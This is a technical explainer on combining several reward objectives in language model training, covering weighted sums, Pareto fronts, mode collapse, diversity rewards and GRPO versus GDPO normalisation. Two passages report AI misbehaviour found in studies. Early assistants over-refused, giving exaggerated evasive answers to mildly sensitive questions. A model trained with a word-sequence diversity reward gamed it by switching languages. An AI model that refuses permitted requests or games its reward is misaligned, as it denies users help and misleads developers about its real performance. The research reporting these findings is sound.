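If C were slightly better, scoring 0.55 on both objectives, it would have the highest total for any w between 0.45 and 0.55. If it scored 0.8 on both, it would have the highest total for any w between 0.2 and 0.8. Tuning the weights therefore works well when a response can satisfy both objectives without losing much on either. It fails in this example because C loses more than half of each.

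An uneven base model can sometimes make C the most likely response. Suppose the base model gives A 90%, C 9.9% and B only 0.1%. If the developer puts all the weight on safety and sets β to 0.2, C's probability rises to 47%, just ahead of A's at 45%. B has a higher reward than C, but the base model hardly ever produces it. The KL penalty has to be strong for this to work, because at β = 0.05, with the same weights, B's probability is 99.8%.

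### The argument from randomising

Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) claim in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that weighted sums cannot reach the non-convex parts of the Pareto front. An option is on the Pareto front if no other option is better on one objective without being worse on another. A, B and C are all on it. On a graph of helpfulness against safety, C lies in a dent behind the straight line from A to B, so maximising a weighted sum never selects it.

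One objection to this claim is that a language model samples its responses and can therefore randomise. A model that gives A half the time and B half the time averages 0.5 on each objective, which beats C on both. Changing the proportions gives any other point on the line between A and B.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that whenever a system may randomise, the average scores it can achieve form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that with K objectives, a mix of at most K policies that don't randomise can reach any optimum, provided the developer always prefers to improve one objective when the others stay the same.

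Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) prove in *Panacea* that weighted sums recover the whole Pareto front if the language model can represent every distribution over responses and training finds the maximum for every set of weights. Bao and colleagues' claim is therefore wrong about average scores under these conditions. C isn't on the Pareto front of average scores, because the mixture beats it.

The mixture never gives a response that is both helpful and safe. Whether that matters depends on how the developer judges responses. It does matter, for example, if a response is only as good as the lower of its two scores.

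| | Half A, half B | Always C |
|---|---|---|
| Average helpfulness | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Average safety | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Lower of the two averages | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Average of each response's lower score | 0 | 0.45 |

In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) explain when each of the last two rows applies. *Scalarised expected returns* means averaging each objective and then judging the averages. It suits a company that processes many videos a day and cares about average power use and delay. *Expected scalarised returns* means judging each outcome and then averaging the judgements. It suits a patient who will undergo a treatment only once and so cares about their own outcome, not the average over other patients. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) gives the example of a commuter. If only the average journey time matters,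 early days make up for late ones, but someone who has to be on time every day needs a different plan.

The two methods give the same result under a weighted sum because the sum depends only on the separate averages, as in the earlier comparison of two assistants. A developer who trains on a weighted sum therefore cannot express a preference for C over the mixture.

For some objectives this is no loss. If the aim is to limit computing costs, a short response offsets a long one. Safety and helpfulness are more like the patient's treatment, because refusing one user does not help another who receives dangerous instructions. The argument from randomising is mathematically correct, but it is little help to a developer who wants each response to be acceptable.

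A developer may need both kinds of judgement for the same objective. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a worker who handles toxic substances. A high dose can harm the worker in a single day, and low doses can add up to harm over months. A series of answers that are each harmless but together explain something dangerous would raise a similar problem.

Averages are also hard to control by adjusting weights. In the example, every mixture of A and B has the same total at equal weights, so the KL penalty alone determines the split. At β = 0.01, raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the ratio of A to B from 50:50 to 88:12. At 0.55, the model almost never gives B, and safety is neglected. *SURF* (2026) examines this uneven response to weights in general and proposes a way to choose weights that spreads the results evenly along the front.

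Adding a third score can solve the problem that reweighting cannot. If that score is the lower of helpfulness and safety, with weight m, the totals for A and B stay at 0.5 while C's rises to 0.45 + 0.45m, so C wins when m is above about 0.11. The objective is still a weighted sum, but one of its terms now depends on both helpfulness and safety.

Randomising does not address Bao and colleagues' other objection, that a high enough helpfulness score can hide a severe safety violation. Their experiment doesn't test this objection, because they did not compare ways of combining rewards. They gave 91 difficult prompts to four current models and found that only 13.7% of the responses dealt properly with the conflict or ambiguity in the request.

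### Anthropic's overcautious assistant

Early language model assistants show how one objective can displace another. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many of their early models gave the same exaggerated responses to any remotely sensitive question. For example, the models would recommend therapy if a user expressed any displeasure.

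The team had trained a single reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, so the balance between the two depended on the data and the mixture of prompts rather than on explicit weights. The researchers then scored the trained model separately on the two types of prompt. Its harmlessness scores were at the upper end of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were ordinary. They concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

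The researchers give two reasons. The first is that saying "I can't answer that" is enough to get a very good harmlessness score and is easier to learn than being helpful. The second is that crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two responses, so the data showed what to avoid but not what an excellent response to a harmful request would look like. The researchers wanted the model to act like a "hostage negotiator", who explains the problem and tries to change the person's mind.

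Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. This is a form of reweighting, so it could not supply the missing information about good responses. If the reward model has never learned to score a hostage negotiator's response above a flat refusal, no weight on its harmlessness scores will make the negotiator's response score higher.

Anthropic's next paper on the subject, *Constitutional AI* (2022), attributes the problem to the labels. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and after one objectionable question the assistant could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. The paper therefore aimed to train an assistant that always engages with a request and explains any refusal. In effect, it tried to improve the response that satisfies both objectives rather than adjust their relative weight.

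Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, also used Anthropic's comparison data but found that the other objective was ignored. They trained 54 reward models, based on small language models, on helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons or both. On one set of dangerous requests, the harmlessness-only models correctly preferred a refusal 96% of the time. Of the cases that at least one single-objective model got right, the models trained on both kinds of data got only 43% right.

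That measure, which they call retention, can be low simply because the models are guessing. If two models guess at random, at least one will be right on 75% of pairs, and a third random guesser will retain only half of those. But guessing cannot explain a score of 96%, so the joint models had lost much of what models could learn from the harmlessness data. They did retain 87% of correct choices about offensive requests.

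Even when the joint models chose correctly, their scores were closer to zero than those of the single-objective models. Tanwar and Atanasova traced part of the conflict to neurons that both objectives use. Copying these neurons' activity into a joint model pushed it in one direction if the activity came from a helpfulness-only model and in the opposite direction if it came from a harmlessness-only model. Training one reward model on all the data avoids adding two scores, but one objective can still override the other inside the model.

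### Weights fitted to joint rankings

OpenAI's rule-based rewards are the best case for a carefully tuned sum. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, started with a reward model that had learned only about helpfulness and added a safety reward:

R_total = R_helpful + Σ w_i φ_i.

Each φ_i is a feature of the response. Many are the probability, according to a language model, that a simple statement is true, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental". The researchers chose the weights in four steps:

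1. They sorted requests into those the model should answer, those it should refuse briefly and those it should decline with empathy, such as requests about self-harm. Each type has its own set of 18 to 23 features.
2. For each of about 6,700 prompts, they generated four responses of known quality. For a request to refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with the forbidden content.
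3. For each pair in which response a should rank above response b, they calculated the loss max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a)), which is zero once a leads by at least one point.
4. They adjusted the weights to make the average loss as small as possible.

This solves the problem of units. The helpfulness reward stays fixed during fitting, so the safety weights adapt to its scale. If the helpfulness model scores a dangerous answer 4 points higher than a proper refusal, the safety terms have to favour the refusal by at least 5. If OpenAI replaces the helpfulness model, it can refit the weights in a few minutes on a laptop.

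The method also limits compensation, because some features measure several qualities together. One is the probability that a response is "ideal", which the researchers calculate by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant statements and normalising. A refusal that contains forbidden content scores low on this feature, however polite it is. The feature has the same role as the third score in the three-response example.

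Human evaluators, who did not know which model had written each response, compared the resulting model with two others. One was trained only on helpfulness, and the other was also trained on safety comparisons made by humans.

| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

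The rule-based model avoided most of the loss in helpfulness caused by training on human safety data, but it was less safe than the model trained on that data. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, an automated check found unsafe content in about 4% of the rule-based model's responses, compared with 0.2% for the model trained on human safety data and 31% for the helpfulness-only model.

Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand. They scored ideal responses 1, responses with forbidden content −1, and other responses at even intervals in between. They then tried multiplying these scores by ten. The table shows how often medium-sized models refused in the ideal style.

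| Safety reward | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 0.0% |
| Hand-set scores | 2.9% |
| Hand-set scores × 10 | 67.5% |
| Fitted weights | 76.7% |

The two hand-set rewards rank responses identically and differ only in scale. With the smaller one, the model neglected refusal style almost completely. The larger one avoided this, but models trained with either hand-set reward generally refused more safe requests than those trained with the fitted weights.

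In the first version of the baseline with human safety data, safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, yet the trained model refused every safe request in the test set. Only a third of the comparisons for safe requests included a refusal marked as bad, so the reward model learned to score needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Mu and colleagues fixed this by adding bad refusals to all of those comparisons, and used the corrected version in the tests above.

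Fitting works only if some set of weights can produce the desired ranking. With helpfulness and safety as the only features, no positive weights could rank C above both A and B. Mu and colleagues check the fitted reward on held-out comparisons before any reinforcement learning, so a developer using their method would find this problem early. If errors remain, they suggest adding features or replacing the linear formula.

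Rule-based rewards need a clear policy on how to rank responses. According to The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI has used them in safety training since GPT-4, but they are harder to apply to subjective tasks such as writing a good essay. For those tasks, developers can combine a few explicit rules with human comparisons.

### Changing the weights during training

Later experiments suggest that the right weights also depend on the model. Lu and Jiang trained language models to solve math problems correctly, concisely and clearly, using nine established ways of combining objectives. These included a plain weighted sum, weights that change during training and several methods that adjust the direction of each update.

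With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, nearly every method made the answers shorter and clearer but less accurate. With the newer Qwen3-1.7B and the same training procedure, only the plain weighted sum had this effect, while one other method failed to learn at all. Among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell in all but one. A weighting that works for one model may therefore cause another to neglect an objective, even if the rewards and the developer's priorities stay the same.

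Lu and Jiang then used their covariance condition to adjust the weights, raising an objective's weight only when its covariance with the training signal fell below a target. On the mathematics test with Qwen2.5-1.5B, final accuracy was 43.5%, compared with 35.8% for fixed weights. Accuracy still fell 10 points from its peak during training, compared with 15 for fixed weights. On an easier set of problems, where all the objectives were already improving together, the method did about as well as the plain sum.

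## Loss of variety in the outputs

A model can satisfy every objective in a sum and still write nearly the same response each time. This is a fault when more than one good response exists. Suppose a user asks for a US state whose name begins with "New". The base model might name any of the fifty states, but only New Hampshire, New Jersey, New Mexico and New York are correct. A trained model that spreads its answers over those four has rightly lost most of the base model's variety, but one that always answers New York has collapsed, because it has also lost the variety among correct answers.

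A trained model's variety can be usefully compared with that of the base model after its unsatisfactory outputs are filtered out. Each added objective filters out more, so a model trained on five objectives should usually be less varied than a model trained on one. Mode collapse means that the trained model is much less varied than the filtered base model. Variety has no value among bad outputs. For example, the ring of samples from two added energies was wide but missed the clusters of both datasets.

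### Counting one preference several times

Multiplying distributions can narrow them even when every factor is identical. A normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ² has density proportional to exp(−(x − μ)²/2σ²). The product of n copies is proportional to exp(−n(x − μ)²/2σ²), which is a normal distribution with variance σ²/n. Four copies halve the standard deviation, and a hundred copies cut it to a tenth.

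This narrowing is correct when the distributions express uncertainty about one unknown number, but wrong when they describe a range of acceptable outputs. Four independent thermometers do measure a temperature more precisely than one. But suppose good bedtime stories average 500 words with a standard deviation of 100, so that most have between 300 and 700. Adding the scores from four scorers that have each learned this range would favour stories of 400 to 600 words, although nobody asked for a narrower range.

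Reward models for different objectives can reward some of the same features, such as length. If each reward is r_i = s + u_i, where s is the shared part and u_i is specific to objective i, then the sum of n rewards is ns + Σu_i, and the optimum contains the factor exp(ns/β). For the shared part, this is the same as dividing β by n. Suppose five reward models each give the longer of two otherwise equal responses an extra 0.5 points. If the base model considers the two equally likely and β = 1, training on one reward model makes the longer response 62% likely, and training on all five makes it 92% likely.

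Summing also makes the shared feature outweigh the specific ones. If s and all the u_i are independent and have equal variance, s accounts for half the variance of any single reward, but 81/(81 + 9), or 90%, of the variance of a sum of nine. Averaging the nine rewards undoes the sharpening but leaves that share at 90%. To restore the balance, a developer has to remove the shared feature from most of the scorers.

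Rewards that look different can overlap in their effects. Hamidieh and colleagues trained 20 small language models, each on one simple property of text, such as formality, readability or variety of vocabulary. They measured how far each model's log-probabilities had shifted from the base model's on a common set of responses. These shifts varied along only about half as many effective directions as the rewards did, even though the changes to the models' weights were almost unrelated to one another. Multiplying the probabilities of such models would probably apply some of the same changes several times.

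### Counting the base model more than once

Separately trained models also share a base model. Suppose the base model gives response A 60% and response B 40%, and a developer trains two models on rewards that treat A and B equally. Both models still give 60% and 40%. Multiplying the two models' probabilities gives 0.36 for A and 0.16 for B, which renormalise to 69% and 31%, although neither reward favours A. Combining ten such models in this way would give A 98%.

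The correction follows from the formula for the ideal optimum. Each trained model is

π_i = π0 · exp(r_i/β) / Z_i,

so the product of two is

π1 · π2 = π0² · exp((r1 + r2)/β) / (Z1 · Z2).

The optimum for the summed reward contains π0 only once, which is why the rule given in the first section divides by π0:

π* ∝ π1 · π2 / π0.

For n models, the divisor is π0 to the power n − 1. In the example, dividing 0.36 by 0.6 and 0.16 by 0.4 restores the original 60% and 40%. Razo and Cohen (2026) note more generally in *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* that multiplying two posteriors, or updated beliefs, usually counts their shared prior twice.

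Another solution is to use exponents that sum to one. The geometric mean √(π1 · π2) contains √π0 twice, so the base model counts once without any division. But this averages the rewards to (r1 + r2)/2, which has the same effect as summing them and doubling β. The table shows the difference when the summed reward favours B by 0.6 points and β = 1.

| Combination | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
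| π1 · π2 | 55% | 45% |
| √(π1 · π2) | 53% | 47% |
| π1 · π2 / π0 | 45% | 55% |

Only the last row matches a model trained on the sum. The first two rows favour A because, as Razo and Cohen note, raising a whole product to a positive power never changes the ranking of outcomes. Taking the square root restores some variety to the samples, but it makes no difference to a developer who always picks the most likely output.

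In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) tuned copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. To generate text, they raised each model's token probabilities to an exponent, with the exponents summing to one, and picked the token with the highest product at each step. With equal exponents, the total reward was 12.8% higher than from averaging the models' parameters. For harmlessness and humour, the method did worse than retraining on the summed reward. Always picking the top token gives one response per prompt, so these results don't measure variety.

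### Opinions and separate requirements

Statisticians use a product with exponents that sum to one, called a *logarithmic pool*, to merge the forecasts of several experts. For a yes-or-no event, the pool's log-odds are the weighted average of the experts' log-odds. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) interprets this average as the belief of a hypothetical expert. If all the experts share a prior, the hypothetical expert's evidence is as strong as theirs is on average.

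Two axioms support the pool:

- **Unanimity preservation.** If every expert gives the same distribution, the pool must return it. Two forecasts of 70% should give 70%, but the plain product gives 84%.
- **External Bayesianity.** Pooling the opinions and then updating on new evidence must give the same result as updating each opinion first. The evidence multiplies each opinion by a likelihood q, so pooling afterwards raises q to the sum of the exponents. The two results agree for all evidence only if that sum is one.

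*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) credits Christian Genest's 1984 work with the result that logarithmic pooling satisfies both axioms. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) reports a converse, that logarithmic pooling with exponents that sum to one is the only externally Bayesian rule in which the pooled value at each outcome depends only on that outcome and the experts' values there.

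Razo and Cohen show that other axioms give each input an exponent of one. If the inputs are separate factors instead of rival opinions, a uniform second input should leave the first unchanged, and an update to one input should carry over in full to the result. Multiplying an 80% forecast by a 50% forecast and renormalizing leaves it at 80%. An equal-weight pool lowers it to 67%, because it gives half the weight to the 50% forecast, which carries no evidence.

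When two models are trained from the same base model, the base resembles a common prior, which should count once, but their rewards are separate requirements, which should each apply in full. The formula π1 · π2 / π0 does both, where π0 is the base model and π1 and π2 are the trained models. If the second model has learned nothing, π2 equals π0 and the formula returns π1, whereas the geometric mean would halve the first reward. However, the formula doesn't correct for overlap between rewards, so if both models learned the same objective, it wrongly counts that objective twice.

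Averaging can also weaken the learned changes too much. Hamidieh and colleagues found that changes learned from weakly correlated rewards partly cancelled in a weighted average, so the combined model stayed closer to the base model than a directly trained model did. The training methods in those tests discarded the scale of the reward, so the directly trained model moved about as far as any single expert. The researchers compensated by multiplying the combined change in log-probability by a factor γ, which is equivalent to replacing β with β/γ. If n changes are unrelated and equally large, their average is 1/√n times as large as each, so averaging four of them halves the size and requires γ = 2 to restore it.

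Exponents that sum to one do not guarantee variety either. In *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained five diffusion models on CIFAR-10, leaving a different two of the ten image classes out of each model's training data. They measured the distance between generated and real images using FID, where lower is better. Averaging the models' scores at every step, which roughly corresponds to taking a geometric mean of their distributions, gave an FID of 7.13, while picking one model at random for each image gave 5.86. The researchers suggest that averaging may concentrate on images that are likely under all the models, and in this test no class was in all five training sets. FID reflects image quality as well as variety, so the comparison does not isolate the loss of variety.

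### Collapse under a single reward

Training on one reward can also reduce variety, and researchers disagree about the cause. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* says that training avoids collapse because of the KL penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the base model gives every action some probability, the optimum does too, and concludes that the model cannot collapse onto a few actions.

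GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They start from the same optimum and compare two outputs a and b:

log(π*(a)/π*(b)) = log(π0(a)/π0(b)) + (R(a) − R(b))/β.

If two outputs are equally likely under the base model, a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001 makes the higher-reward one 2.7 × 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. The less likely output still has a positive probability, as the proof requires, but nobody will ever sample it.

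GX-Chen and colleagues also identify a problem when rewards are equal, as they often are in mathematics training, where every correct answer scores 1. The second term is then zero, so the ratio between the outputs' probabilities stays the same as in the base model at any β. If the base model uses one valid method a thousand times as often as another, so does the optimum. They consider this a lack of variety because they want every high-reward output to have a high probability. Compared with the filtered base model, however, the optimum has lost no variety, since the imbalance existed before training.

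When both the rewards and the base probabilities differ, β determines which output the trained model prefers. In one simulation, the output with the higher reward (1.0 against 0.75) was less likely under the base model, with a log-probability of −5.95 against −4.05. By the formula, the preference should switch at β = 0.25/1.90, or 0.132, and the trained model's preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

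The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the runs with ordinary training collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The formula predicts less collapse than this, unless the base model's preference was already extreme. Some of the collapse probably came from the training process.

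*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes the loss of variety to maximising average reward, and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. Without a KL penalty, this makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward, so two equally good answers become equally likely. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the loss to the direction of the KL divergence that training implicitly minimises, because it lets a model fit some likely regions of the target distribution and neglect others. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also propose other divergences. They note that training on checkable answers often makes a model more accurate on one attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts.

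These explanations are compatible, since a model may have a narrow target or fit a broad one badly. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the choice of divergence matters less for a flexible model, which can fit a target with several peaks under either direction of the divergence. Changing the divergence would not help if the target had only one peak.

Their remedy, called MARA, changes the target by adjusting the reward. It leaves rewards below a threshold alone. Above the threshold, it picks a good output z that the base model considers likely, and gives every good output y the reward

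R(z) + β · log(π0(z)/π0(y)).

Substituting this into the formula for π* cancels π0(y), so all the good outputs become equally likely. The adjustment can be tiny. If the base model favoured answer 1 over answer 2 by 60% to 40%, answer 2 would need only 0.004 extra points at β = 0.01.

In the test with 1 and 2, many MARA runs gave both answers about equally often. The evidence from open-ended chat is weaker. Two versions of MARA averaged 4.14 and 4.62 distinct kinds of response, compared with 3.96 for GRPO and 4.01 for the base model, with standard errors of about 0.25. GRPO had therefore caused little measurable loss of variety for MARA to repair. A second measure, based on similarity of meaning, showed no improvement over GRPO. In a drug design task that rewarded both binding strength and ease of synthesis, MARA raised the number of unique high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834, but the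 number of structurally different groups fell from 67 to 59.

### What summing adds

A single reward can produce all these effects, so a collapsed model is not evidence that summing caused the collapse. Summing matters because it changes the reward gap R(a) − R(b). Adding n independent rewards of equal spread makes the typical gap √n times as large, so adding four rewards without changing β has roughly the effect of halving β. If all the rewards favour the same feature equally, the gap it creates is n times as large. Advice to consult a professional, which models trained on raw rewards tend to repeat, may be an example of a stock phrase that gains reward from several scorers.

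Conflicting rewards can instead preserve variety by cancelling out. If one reward favours output a by one point and another favours output b by one point, their sum favours neither, and the model produces a and b in the same ratio as the base model. Optimising for the sum can therefore concentrate the outputs less than optimising for either reward alone.

A minor objective can also reduce variety by breaking ties. If the base model gives 20 correct proofs equal probability, the ideal optimum for correctness alone keeps them equally likely. Adding a style score that slightly favours one proof can give it nearly all the probability, as with the hundred jokes in the first section, even if all 20 have acceptable style.

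The earlier test for separable objectives, which compares models trained on single rewards with one trained on the sum, could also measure how summing affects variety. To do this, the developer would choose β separately for each model so that all of them end up equally far from the base model in KL divergence. Differences in variety would then not simply reflect a stronger push away from the base model. The developer would still have to compare each model with the base model filtered by that model's own objectives.

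### Rewarding variety directly

A developer can also make variety an objective. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a method called Darling, which works in three steps:

1. The model writes several responses to the same prompt.
2. A trained classifier groups the responses that mean the same thing. Each response's diversity is the share of the other responses that differ from it. If two of four jokes use the same pun and the other two are unique, the repeated jokes score 2/3 and the unique ones score 1.
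3. The algorithm scales diversity to between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the quality reward.

Diversity depends on the whole group of responses, so a response loses value as it becomes common. The formula for π* does not apply because it assumes a fixed reward for each response.

Li and colleagues multiplied quality by diversity to avoid mismatched scales. In mathematics, where quality is 0 or 1, multiplication also ensures that a wrong answer gets no reward for being unusual. But a product depends on the zero point of the quality reward, which is arbitrary for a Bradley–Terry model. If two poor responses each have a quality of −2, the one with a diversity of 1 gets a reward of −2 and the one with a diversity of 0.5 gets −1, so the more unusual response gets the lower reward.

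The table compares multiplication with addition on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Both signals were rescaled before they were added. The table also shows a test of the step in GRPO that divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares responses, and is corrected for length. The last column gives the number of distinct responses on NoveltyBench, a test of variety.

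| Training | Win rate | Distinct responses |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| Quality only, with division | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| Quality only, without division | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| Quality plus diversity | 53.2% | 5.23 |
| Quality times diversity, with division | 51.6% | 3.35 |
| Quality times diversity, without division (Darling) | 55.2% | 5.49 |

Adding a diversity reward to the quality reward recovered nearly all the variety that training on quality had removed. Multiplying the two rewards did slightly better on both measures here, but slightly worse on two sets of prompts from another benchmark, ArenaHard, where the confidence intervals overlapped. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for rewarding diversity, but only weak evidence that multiplying the rewards works better than adding them.

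Dividing by the standard deviation gives every prompt the same influence, even when its responses are almost equally good and their scores differ mainly because of noise. Removing this step accounts for 3.8 of the 6.4 points by which Darling's win rate exceeds that of standard GRPO. The removal adds little variety on its own, but much more when combined with the diversity reward. In mathematics, where the rewards contain no noise, removing the step made little difference.

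The results were similar with a 70-billion-parameter model. Darling raised the win rate from 73.3% under GRPO to 80.4%, and the number of distinct responses from 2.31 to 4.26. The starting model had 2.95, so Darling also made the outputs more varied than they were before this training. When asked four times for one shop that sells leather wallets, the starting model always recommended Amazon, while the Darling model recommended Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again.

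Variety also helped on competition mathematics. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, Darling solved 26.9% of problems on a single attempt, compared with 23.4% for GRPO. It solved 61.0% at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 53.4% for GRPO and 50.2% for the starting model. With a 14-billion-parameter model, Darling's gains over GRPO were 1.9 percentage points on a single attempt and 10.2 on 128 attempts.

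These gains depend on how the reward measures diversity. When Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with a count of word sequences that appeared in no other response, single-attempt accuracy fell to 22.5%, below GRPO's. The model often earned the diversity reward by switching to another language or adding remarks about how hard the problem was.

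## What a summed reward hides from the training algorithm

The optimum π* depends on the total reward of every possible response, but a training algorithm usually gets only a few sampled responses to each prompt and the total reward for each response. The total doesn't show which objectives a response satisfied. Rescaling the totals can also remove the weights that a developer gave the objectives.

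### How GRPO scores a response

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-R1, scores each response against others to the same prompt:

1. The model writes a group of responses to one prompt, often between 4 and 16.
2. The developer's scorers rate each response j, and the weighted ratings add up to a total R_j.
3. The algorithm computes an *advantage* for each response, A_j = (R_j − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R), using only the totals in that group.
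4. Training makes every token of a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A larger advantage has a larger effect, up to a limit on how far one update can go.

The older PPO algorithm trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which is cheaper.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two responses, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only which response scored higher. In the Nvidia paper on GDPO from January 2026, Liu and colleagues give an example that sums two rewards, each 0 or 1. If one response totals 0 and the other 1, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. The advantages are the same if the totals are 0 and 2, even though the better response now satisfies both objectives instead of one.

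Adding the rewards loses information too. Suppose one response is correct but badly formatted, and another is wrong but well formatted. Both total 1, so both advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from the pair. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that responses with the same weighted total always get the same advantage, even when their separate scores differ.

That is acceptable if the weights express the developer's real priorities, because two responses with equal totals are then equally good. Treating a lead of 2 like a lead of 1 is harder to defend, because the developer considers the larger lead better.

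### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO, or Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, changes the order of the steps. It computes a separate advantage for each reward k,

A_k,j = (r_k,j − mean of r_k) / (standard deviation of r_k),

then adds them with weights, Σ w_k A_k,j. A final normalisation over the whole batch of prompts keeps the updates from growing as the developer adds rewards. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, had proposed the same separate normalisation four months earlier, without the final step.

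The table shows the two responses' advantages under three methods, with equal weights and before GDPO's final step.

| Totals | GRPO | GRPO without division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1, 1 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| 1 and 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

GDPO restores the difference between the first two rows, but it doesn't help with the last. When one response satisfies only the first objective and the other only the second, each gets 0.71 for one reward and −0.71 for the other, which cancel. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO gives non-zero advantages to three responses with rewards of (1, 1, 0) on one objective and (0, 0, 1) on the other, but by their formula these advantages also cancel. Whenever two rewards have the same total for every response in a group, one is a constant minus the other, so their normalised values are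 exact opposites.

Leaving out the division also separates the first two rows, so Liu and colleagues compared all three methods on a tool-calling task. They trained small Qwen2.5 models with four responses per prompt. A format reward of 0 or 1 checked the structure of the output, and a correctness reward from −3 to 3 compared the tool calls with the right ones. They tested the models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, and the figures are averages over five runs.

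| Training | Accuracy (1.5B) | Correct format (1.5B) | Accuracy (3B) | Correct format (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% | not reported | not reported |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Liu and colleagues trained three models on mathematics problems, using 16 responses per problem. Each response earned 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

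| Model | Accuracy before | GRPO | GDPO | Over the limit before | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Both methods lost some accuracy on these problems in exchange for shorter answers, and GDPO lost less. Across all three models and five benchmarks, GDPO had fewer over-long answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and equal in one. With the smallest model, GRPO's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 training steps, while GDPO's kept rising.

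The researchers also trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on coding, with one reward for the share of tests passed and another for length. GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks, with similar numbers of over-long answers. When they added a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods had nearly equal pass rates, but GDPO produced fewer over-long answers and fewer bugs on all four benchmarks.

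### Why a weight can cancel

GRPO's division can also make a weight meaningless. Suppose all the rewards except one are constant within a group. The total for response j is then

R_j = C + λs_j,

where C is the constant part, s_j is the reward that varies and λ is its weight. The mean is C plus λ times the mean of s, and the standard deviation is λ times the standard deviation of s. Therefore

When the training algorithm subtracts the mean from the weighted scores and divides by their standard deviation, any positive weight λ cancels out of the advantage, A_j = λ(s_j − mean of s) / (λ · standard deviation of s) = (s_j − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s). Changing λ therefore has no effect on the advantage in this case.

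The weight cancels out, so λ = 0.01 gives the same advantages as λ = 100. In practice, programmers add a tiny number such as 10⁻⁶ to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the weight matters only when the spread of λs is about that small.

Such groups are common when the main reward is either right or wrong. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time gets all 16 attempts wrong in 44% of groups. In the first section's example, the ideal optimum neglected formatting because it was worth only 0.01 points, against 10 for a correct answer. But when every answer to a hard problem is wrong, GRPO's advantages depend only on formatting, and they are as large as they would be if formatting were worth 10 points. GRPO therefore doesn't simply move the model towards the π* of the weighted sum.

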